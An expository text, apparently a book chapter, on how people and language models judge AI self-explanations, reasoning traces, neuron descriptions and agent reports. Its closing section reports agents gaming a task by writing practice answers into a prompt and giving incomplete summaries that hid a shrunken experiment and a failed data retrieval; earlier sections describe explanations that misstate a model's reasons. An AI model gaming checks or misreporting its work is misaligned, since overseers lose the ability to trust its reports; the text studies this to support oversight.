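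## Predicting a model's behaviour from what it says about itself

A housing lawyer can catch a chatbot's mistake about a lease because she knows what leases usually contain. But she can't use that knowledge to judge whether the chatbot's explanation describes how it reached its answer. The context she lacks is the model's computation, which nobody can see by reading the text.

The best-developed way to judge an explanation without the explainer's context is the simulation test, in which a reader uses the explanation to predict what the model will do with other inputs.

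### Why plausibility cannot establish faithfulness

As in the earlier example of a bank's model that cites an applicant's debts, a reader uses what she knows about the world to judge whether an explanation is plausible, so she would reach the same verdict whatever the model had computed.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that bacon is pork, which people don't commonly eat in Morocco because the country is mostly Muslim. The explanation is factually correct and supports the answer. Someone who read this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes again when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered no.

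Anyone can ask GPT-4 the second question and see that its explanation misleads readers about how it answers similar questions, although its answer doesn't reveal how it reached the first one.

### How the test works

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions, called counterfactuals.
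3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decides whether they imply an answer to each new question. If they don't, the researchers drop that question.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones the person inferred.

Most of the human judgments concerned yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. Each explanation had ten new questions, and three people judged each one.

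The third step needs a rule about what readers may assume. The explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, but only to someone who knows that pigs are omnivores. The researchers told readers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to use their own knowledge for anything it left out. If a model wrongly treated pigs as herbivores, it would say that pigs can't use chopsticks and lose a point, even if its explanation was accurate. A low score can therefore result from a difference between the model's knowledge and the reader's.

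The first of the two scores is precision. Let n be the number of new questions to which the explanation implies an answer, and m the number on which the model gives that answer. Then

precision = m / n.

The second score, generality, measures how varied those questions are. If sim(a, b) is the similarity of two questions, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, then

generality = 1 − Σ sim(a, b) / (n(n − 1)).

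The formula averages the similarity over all ordered pairs of different questions and subtracts that average from 1. One of the study's similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can".

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The new questions are whether sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches can fly, and whether bats can swim. The explanation implies yes for the four birds but nothing about bats, so the bat question is not counted. The model answers yes for sparrows and owls and no for penguins and ostriches, so precision is 2/4, or 0.5. Any two of the four bird questions share one word ("fly") out of three, so the similarity of each pair is 1/3 and generality is about 0.67.

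The model's answer about penguins was correct, but it lowered the precision score because the explanation had led the reader to expect a different answer. Precision measures whether the reader can predict the model's answers, not whether those answers or the explanation are correct.

If the explanation had been that all eagles can fly, it would have applied only to questions such as whether young, old or wild eagles can fly. The model would probably answer yes to all three, giving a precision of 1. But any two of these questions share two words out of four, so generality would be only 0.5. Scoring explanations on precision alone would therefore favour those that predict the model's answers to only a narrow range of questions.

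### Precision and plausibility in 2023

In the study, people's inferences matched GPT-4's answers to the yes/no questions 81% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. For GPT-3.5, the match rate was about 77% either way. The researchers checked that the test could detect bad explanations by making a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and the match rate fell from 83% to 38%.

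The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Each question had four explanations, one of each kind from each model. Among these, plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated (0.012 by Pearson's measure and 0.021 by Spearman's). Ratings from different people correlated at about 0.38, so the raters partly agreed about which explanations were plausible, but their shared judgments apparently had little to do with how well an explanation predicted the model's behaviour.

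Chen and colleagues argue that noise in the scores cannot account for this result, but the noise could hide a modest relationship. Nearly half of the new questions dropped out, so each precision score for the yes/no questions came from about six answers. One different answer would move a score by 17 points. Both models are also old now. Still, the finding gave an early reason to doubt that training models on human approval would make their explanations more useful for predicting their behaviour.

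### Summaries and medical advice

Readers can't predict the exact wording of a summary the way they can predict a yes or no, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test by splitting each explanation into small units of information. Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news article includes the key event and a quotation. A new article is a valid test only if it contains both. If the model's summary of the new article mentions the event but leaves out the quotation, precision is 1/2.

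For medical advice, the researchers separated the patient's details from the suggestions. A new case counted if it included all the patient details in the explanation. Precision was the share of the explained suggestions that the model made again in that case. In the results below, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations and people judged the units.

| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
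|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The explanations of the summaries scored higher on both generality and precision. But the prompts had asked for high-level explanations, and almost any news summary mentions the key event. A reader could have predicted that without an explanation, so these scores don't show how much the explanations added.

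The medical scores have a different weakness, because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into units and did so correctly for only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the news ones. The researchers attribute the low medical precision to the model failing to follow its explanations. As evidence, they report that precision reached 1.00 when they gave the model its earlier explanation before it wrote the new output. This result makes it less likely that faulty scoring is the whole cause. The model may also have had good reason to change its advice, since a new patient can have every listed symptom and others as well.

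### Prediction with and without the explanation

Researchers usually test what an explanation adds by having people predict the model's answers with and without it. Hong and Roth (2026) did this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted it again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

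Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time. Even so, people became much more confident but not much more accurate, as with several of the explanations in earlier sections.

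The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and helped much less when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations distracted the volunteers. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

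Language models in the same role gained far more. Explanations raised a weaker LLM judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from the scoring. The LLM judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, and declining seems to have counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise their scores just by making them decline less often.

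The LLM judges made the same yes/no prediction as the people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies using a trained model in place of readers by citing earlier evidence that such scores track people's judgments of usefulness. The low agreement between the LLM judges and people is a reason to check whether model scores track people's judgments for each new kind of explanation.

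*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Most pairs differed in only one or two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models predicted what each tested model would decide in the second case, with and without that model's explanation of its decision in the first.

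When predictions are already good, there is little room for an explanation to improve them. The researchers therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Normalised gains for the 18 models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas (6%) and highest on diabetes cases (43%).

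In the sample of models for which the paper lists this figure, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor, most often with the smallest models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

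No people made predictions in this study. People and language models responded so differently in the January experiment that a gain for LLM predictors may not hold for human readers.

### What a pass shows

If an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, it is useful for deciding when to rely on the model, but it may still not describe what caused the model's output.

Suppose the bank's model refuses loans because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanations cite debts. If people in the postcodes it rejects usually have large debts, a reader who believes the explanations will predict most refusals correctly. The test would need to include applicants with large debts in postcodes the model accepts, and applicants with small debts in postcodes it rejects, to expose the error. A simulation test can only rule out explanations that lead to wrong predictions on the cases it includes.

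An explanation can also help by teaching the reader about the subject. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) imagine a method that "explains" a model's answers to calculus questions by teaching calculus. If the model usually gets such questions right, the lessons would help a reader predict its answers without containing anything about the model. To avoid this, they wrote questions with no objectively right answer, such as moral dilemmas. With two small models of the time, none of the explanation methods they tested led to better predictions on average than giving no explanation.

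Later studies measured this problem by using one model's explanation to predict another model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested three open-weight models on reading questions, with GPT-5-mini as the predictor. When GPT-5-mini was given Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy in predicting Llama's answers to other questions on the same passage rose by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy for the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning.

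The same paper also shows that good prose contributes little. A fixed template that quoted the sentence that most influenced the model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as more fluent text, the gain was only about 2 points.

Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison, replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the original normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Models' own explanations had a consistent advantage across all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of how they decide. If so, this knowledge accounts for only a small part of the gain.

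Using a language model as the reader complicates the test, because the reader may be able to predict the answers by doing the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, LLM readers given only the task and the category names predicted another model's classifications more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" made guessing harder, but the highest-scoring "explanations" then just revealed which name each label stood for.

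An explanation can be faithful even if people fail to predict the model's behaviour from it. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of all of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything. Predictions can also fail because models can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who always predicted the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, would reach a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with 36% for predictions made using its explanations.

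Researchers use a related test for descriptions of single neurons, asking a reader to predict when the neuron will be active. For a model's explanation of its own answer, a simulation test is most informative when the stated reason and other likely reasons would lead to different answers in the test cases, and when another model's explanation is much less helpful for predicting those answers.

### What readers infer from a reasoning trace

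A reasoning trace seems to offer a more direct view, because the model writes it before the answer and each new sentence can depend on the earlier ones. Researchers can test this dependence by editing the trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 simple maths problems that both models solved.

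The researchers split each trace into sentences and chose one as the target. They deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. They turned off the random choice of words, so any change in the target had to come from the deletion. Another language model scored how similar the old and new targets were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target if the score was 2 or less, and as having had no influence if it was 8 or more. They excluded cases with scores in between.

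Next, 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about these traces. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. Participants were asked to choose the sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best person scored 48%. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Only the source of the trace mattered, with 38% correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B.

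Readers often agreed on the wrong answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These choices were correct 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 40% according to its results section, which would be 10 of the 25. About six would be correct by chance.

One problem shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about what it should find first. A reader might choose the earlier sentence that repeats the length of the sprints, but deleting that sentence had no such effect, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

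The experiment therefore measured what made the model write a particular sentence, which can differ from what supports that sentence logically. It also didn't measure whether a deletion changed the final answer. A reader could misjudge all of these links and still notice that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540. The results are good evidence that people cannot tell from a trace how the model produced it, at least for these two models and easy problems. They are weaker evidence about whether people can use a trace to check an answer.

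### Which traces help people find errors

In the exam study described earlier, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, which suggests that traces can help with checking. The six-format study by Lim and colleagues, also cited earlier, tested whether the format matters. Participants recruited in university classes saw reasoning on maths, factual and logic problems, some of it correct and some with a planted error. They chose the step with the error or reported that there was none, and at the end they named the format they liked best.

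| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given almost directly | 3 people | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 people | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Reasoning with the most common of several answers | nobody | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 people | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
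| A series of smaller problems | 11 people | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its use | 7 people | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located only 57% of its errors and reported an error in almost a fifth of its correct traces. They located nearly all the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning and raised the fewest false alarms there. They did almost as well at locating errors in the series of smaller problems but raised the most false alarms.

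The researchers conclude that people prefer planned and divided formats even though plain reasoning supports checking better. The overall preference is weak, and much less clear than the difference in performance between plain reasoning and the plan. Only two more people chose the plan than chose plain reasoning, which tied with the series of smaller problems. When rating the traces, people found plain reasoning easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose plain reasoning and 9 the smaller problems. But more people chose the smaller problems when asked about locating errors (13 against 10), confidence in a decision (15 against 4) and critical evaluation (16 against 6).

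The researchers planted the errors, so they knew where each one was, but planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own. Each faulty trace had one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in otherwise correct reasoning, so the changed step could clash with the text around it. When a model makes its own mistake, it often builds the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. Participants also knew to look for errors, which people using a chatbot at home usually don't do.

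The comparison between formats is not quite even either. The 42 faulty traces came from nine problems, and the researchers planted errors in the factual problems only for the smaller-problems and template formats. Those two formats had a different mix of errors from the other four. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the traces could differ in length and detail as well as structure.

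Participants could classify an error they found as a missing step, but this was never correct because the researchers hadn't planted any omissions. The results therefore don't show which format, if any, would help the tenant notice that clause 22 is missing.

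## Rating descriptions of neurons and features inside a model

People also rate descriptions of neurons and features inside a model. They lack context about how the neuron or feature behaves on inputs they don't see.

A neural network consists of neurons, simple units that each combine numbers from other neurons into a single number, the neuron's activation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each neuron in a language model has an activation for every token. A neuron fires when its activation is high. One neuron often fires on several unrelated things, so researchers also study features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

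To describe a neuron or feature, researchers run many texts through the model and record the activations. They give the few texts with the highest activations to another language model, which writes a short description, such as "names of French cities". In the usual human study, raters see the description next to texts that also had high activations and say whether the description fits them.

### Too narrow and too broad

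Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. The 20 with the strongest activations are about Paris, and the remaining 80 are about other capitals. The feature doesn't fire on any of the collection's 300 texts about cities that are not capitals.

| Description | Fits the 20 strongest texts | Fits the texts that make the feature fire (recall) | Texts it fits that make the feature fire (precision) |
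|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 20 of 20 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Capital cities | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Cities | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 400 |

"Paris" is too narrow because it leaves out four fifths of the texts that make the feature fire, and "cities" is too broad because it fits 300 texts that don't make it fire. A rater who sees only the 20 strongest texts would still accept all three descriptions, because those 20 include neither the weaker cases that "Paris" misses nor the texts about other cities on which the feature doesn't fire. The rater could reject only a description that doesn't fit all 20 texts, such as "the Eiffel Tower".

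The explainer often lacks this context too. The chatbot had the tenant's whole lease, but a model given only the 20 Paris texts has no information about the other capitals. The complete record of activations is on the researchers' computer, but it is far too long for anyone to read.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. Neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles when the researchers took its top examples from one collection of texts, and events with dates when they took them from another. Annotators found an average of about 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the collections, each of which contains only a narrow range of possible sentences. In the invented example, a French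 newspaper might suggest the label "Paris" and an Italian one "Rome", and each label would fit its own top examples.

### Scoring a description by prediction

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the rating with a version of the simulation test. GPT-4 first wrote a description of a neuron from its top examples. Then, using only the description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

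r = cov(a, s) / (σ_a × σ_s).

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation of each.

This score can detect both errors if the texts are representative. Suppose the feature's activation is 10 on texts about Paris, 5 on texts about other capitals and 0 on the rest. The predictor outputs 1 where a description fits and 0 where it doesn't. Over all 10,000 texts, "capital cities" scores 0.95, "Paris" 0.71 and "cities" 0.47.

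However, Bills and colleagues added random texts to the ones with the highest activations. In the invented example, a sample might contain the 20 Paris texts and 20 random texts. If none of the random texts made the feature fire and one was about a city that is not a capital, "Paris" and "capital cities" would both score 1.00, and "cities" would score 0.95. A small random sample rarely includes the texts that would expose either error.

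OpenAI's post of the same title reports results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which means, according to OpenAI, that each accounts for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior". The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. These responses gave GPT-4 some of the context that the top-activating examples leave out.

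According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues also checked that people prefer higher-scoring descriptions. If those people judged from the strongest examples, they could have missed the same errors that the score missed.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited the top-scoring 0.6% of descriptions. When one of these descriptions implied that a neuron would fire, the neuron fired 64% of the time. The descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired.

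A low score is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the description is bad or that the neuron has no simple description. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) criticize the usual method, in which a language model predicts activations from a single sentence, for this ambiguity. If a neuron fires on song titles, dated events and something else, any short description is likely to be incomplete.

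Even a description with a perfect score would leave out what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Researchers have used many other scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of them with two simple tests. Both tests start from the correct labels, which mark the inputs that contain the concept a neuron detects. The missing labels test removes half of the labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the description too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

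The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over real neurons in vision and language models.

| Score | Fell when the description became too narrow | Fell when it became too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Overlap (inputs where the description fits and the neuron fires, divided by inputs where either is true) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, unbiased sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
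| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a description fits the top examples measures only recall, which is whether inputs that make the neuron fire fit the description. Most human studies had therefore not checked whether inputs that fit the description make the neuron fire. They could measure even recall only for strong activations, which is why "Paris" would have passed.

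Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, overlap, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. If a neuron fires on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled with its concept affects so few inputs that a score such as plain accuracy barely changes. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to fire rarely.

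Correlation failed on the top-and-random sample because half the sample came from the strongest activations, which made the score behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why the earlier audit found so many errors in high-scoring descriptions.

They also tested the scores on neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Correlation averaged 0.88 with unbiased sampling but 0.66 with top and random inputs, about the same as recall (0.67). The researchers treat their two sanity tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes both may still have other faults.

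### A crowdsourced study that looks beyond the top examples

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, redesigned the human study to measure correlation. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that fit it. The researchers already had the neuron's activation for every image, so they could calculate the correlation between the activations and the raters' selections. Raters therefore didn't need to judge the description or know how the neuron behaves.

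The main obstacle was cost. Each rating cost 0.4 cents, so having three people check all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. Random samples are cheaper but tend to miss rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a certain lizard, a random sample of 90 images has about a 91% chance of containing none.

The researchers instead used importance sampling, which selects more informative images more often. An image was more likely to be chosen if it strongly activated the neuron and if SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimated that it fit the description. To keep these images from distorting the correlation, the calculation gives them less weight. For instance, an image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counts for only 1/50 as much.

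Raters' mistakes were another obstacle. In a trial with known answers, individual ratings were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of images fit a description and two raters independently say that a particular image does. The probability that they are right is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 31%.

Even though both raters agree that the image fits the description, it probably doesn't, because far more images can produce a false match than a true one. The researchers corrected for this with the same formula (Bayes' rule). In one version, they assumed that each description fits 1% of images. In the other, they replaced the 1% with SigLIP's estimate of how likely the particular image was to fit.

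The first version of the paper estimated that importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30, and that the better way of combining ratings cut the cost by another factor of 5. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations*, puts these factors at about 13 and 3, or 40 overall.

The main experiment covered 100 random neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Five methods described each neuron, and two raters checked 90 images for each description. The study covered 1,000 descriptions and cost $720. The table shows average correlations calculated without SigLIP's estimates of whether each image fit the description.

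| Method | How it finds a description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | picks a concept from a list to fit the whole range of activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | picks a concept from a list with an image-text model | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | picks one of the image collection's own categories | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model writes it from the top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
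| MAIA | a language model agent looks at top images and can create or edit others | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The newer methods based on language models did no better overall than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations, as the "Paris" label does, and so produce overly specific descriptions. The language models also gave some neurons accurate, detailed descriptions and others poor ones, which lowered their average.

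The ranking is less certain than this explanation suggests, because the gap between first and second place was only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02. Adding SigLIP's estimates widened the gap to about 0.03 for ResNet-50 and 0.05 for ViT-B/16. But the winning method had used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so those estimates may have favoured it. Two members of the team had also developed the winning method.

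The language models were also fairly weak. Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and MAIA used GPT-4o, so newer models might do better. The researchers expect language models to describe features from a sparse autoencoder better, because each feature tends to stand for one thing and its top examples are more typical. They also note that raters without specialist knowledge might favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones.

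The correlations were low for every method. Raters' mistakes may explain some of this, but a single concept also describes only part of what many neurons respond to.

### Scores that don't require reading the description

Even when a score responds to both errors, the way researchers prepare the texts can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in public data used to score descriptions.

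One common test, called fuzzing, gives a language model a description and a short text with some tokens marked. The model then labels the marked tokens as fitting the description or not. Neuronpedia, a public website about the features inside models, stores the results of many such tests. For texts on which a feature fires, its software usually took a 17-token excerpt with the strongest activation on the ninth token. That token was almost always marked in these excerpts and almost never in the other texts.

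Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and the words of the text and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Chen compared it with the language models' stored answers in 1,001 tests of 500 features from a small version of GPT-2, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the texts that make the feature fire and those that don't. The rule scored 0.979 and the language models 0.838. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect discrimination scores 100, those are about 96 and 68.

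The ninth-token result depends partly on a reconstruction, because Neuronpedia didn't store the marks and Chen had to recreate them from the software. If the software had placed the marks at random in the texts where the feature didn't fire, the rule would have scored 0.880, not clearly better than the language models. Another rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. It works because the texts where the feature didn't fire had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the texts where it did.

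The data released by OpenAI contains a different clue, the order of the scoring texts. For each neuron, the five texts with the highest activations come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and none in the others had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this clue. So someone can get a higher score than GPT-4 without predicting which words make the neuron fire. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

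A rule can succeed by using a clue that the language models ignored, so Chen checked the fuzzing items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 texts on which the feature fired and rejected all five of the others. They rarely followed the position clue, though 16 items are too few to rule out some use of it. They may also have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule did well.

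Chen then cut new texts at random positions to remove the position clue and tested whether predictions depended on the description. The main predictor was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, its average correlation was 0.331 when given the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on a fixed position scored 0.015. Both models' scores therefore came mostly from reading the description.

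A model trained on the stored texts can learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from both the description and the text, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. When Chen tested the first model on the texts cut at random, its score fell to 0.193.

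These results make published scores hard to interpret. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is little evidence of a description's quality if counting marks gives 0.97. Scores from different collections of texts also may not be comparable. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new ones for the same features, although the two sets also differed in length and in how many texts made the feature fire.

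Published rankings may be more reliable than the scores. Features that scored well on the stored texts also tended to score well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen's planned test did not show that the position clue changed the ranking. But the test covered 49 features and one predictor, and Chen doesn't claim that it rules out a change.

Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can reach without reading the description. Testing with shuffled descriptions is also useful, because a score that stays high after shuffling isn't evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

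## Reading an AI agent's report on work nobody watched

The log of an AI agent's work, like the full record of a neuron's activations, is usually too long for anyone to read. An agent may work for hours and make many choices, but the person who set the task gets a short summary.

Suppose the tenant has permission to sublet and asks an agent what rent to charge. Two hours later, it reports that comparable flats rent for $1,450 a month "in the clean set". This may be accurate and still mislead her, because the report leaves out:

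- a rejected alternative (comparing only furnished flats like hers gave $1,700)
- an assumption about her goal (the agent looked at year-long lets, but she wants to sublet for the summer)
- a failed attempt (the largest listings site blocked the agent, so it used a smaller one with old prices)
- the meaning of a name the agent invented (the "clean set" is a file it made by deleting every listing that gave no floor area)

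She might take "clean" to mean reliable. The agent defined the term earlier in its work, but she never saw the definition. Leaving the definition out of the report looks most like the curse of knowledge, though none of the five studies in this section tests it.

The tenant is unlikely to notice any of these omissions, because the report reads as if it were complete. She would have to suspect that the agent had made a choice about furnished flats before she thought to ask about them.

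### Omissions in real runs

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who gave agents research tasks, some lasting over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. In a later trial, a chat summary led one participant to think an experiment had succeeded, but the detailed record showed the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

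*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. The agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the test. A summary that gave only the 100% score would be accurate but misleading.

A careful reader could find these problems in the log, but a log may not mention an alternative that the agent never considered.

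### Showing people the paths an agent did not take

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. She checks the agent's steps against the website and finds no mistake. But the agent has wrongly assumed that all the children live in the state, so she owes a surcharge on arrival. Her request allows more than one correct price, and only she knows which one applies.

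Data analysis often has the same problem, because reasonable analysts can choose different variables and statistical models and reach opposite conclusions. The researchers asked whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, an AI agent carried out nine defensible analyses designed by human experts, and the results ranged from negative to positive.

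The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. For one question, they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just three (the lowest, the median and the highest). They stated what they believed before and after, and the researchers calculated how far the result had moved them:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief).

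Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of advice of 0.6. When people saw several results, the researchers calculated the weight using the most extreme result in the direction the person moved. They treated a high weight on an extreme result as overreliance.

Weight of advice was 0.28 lower (interval 0.15 to 0.41) when people saw several analyses, so the person in the example would end at about 3 instead of 6. The researchers class the standardised effect of −0.63 as very large, though its interval runs from −0.99 to −0.24. People's final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results.

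People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the model but didn't say how. One of them said of other approaches, "I'm not sure what exactly those would entail". These people had some statistical training, and even the single-analysis display listed the agent's choices, whereas the tenant can't tell from her report that the agent made any.

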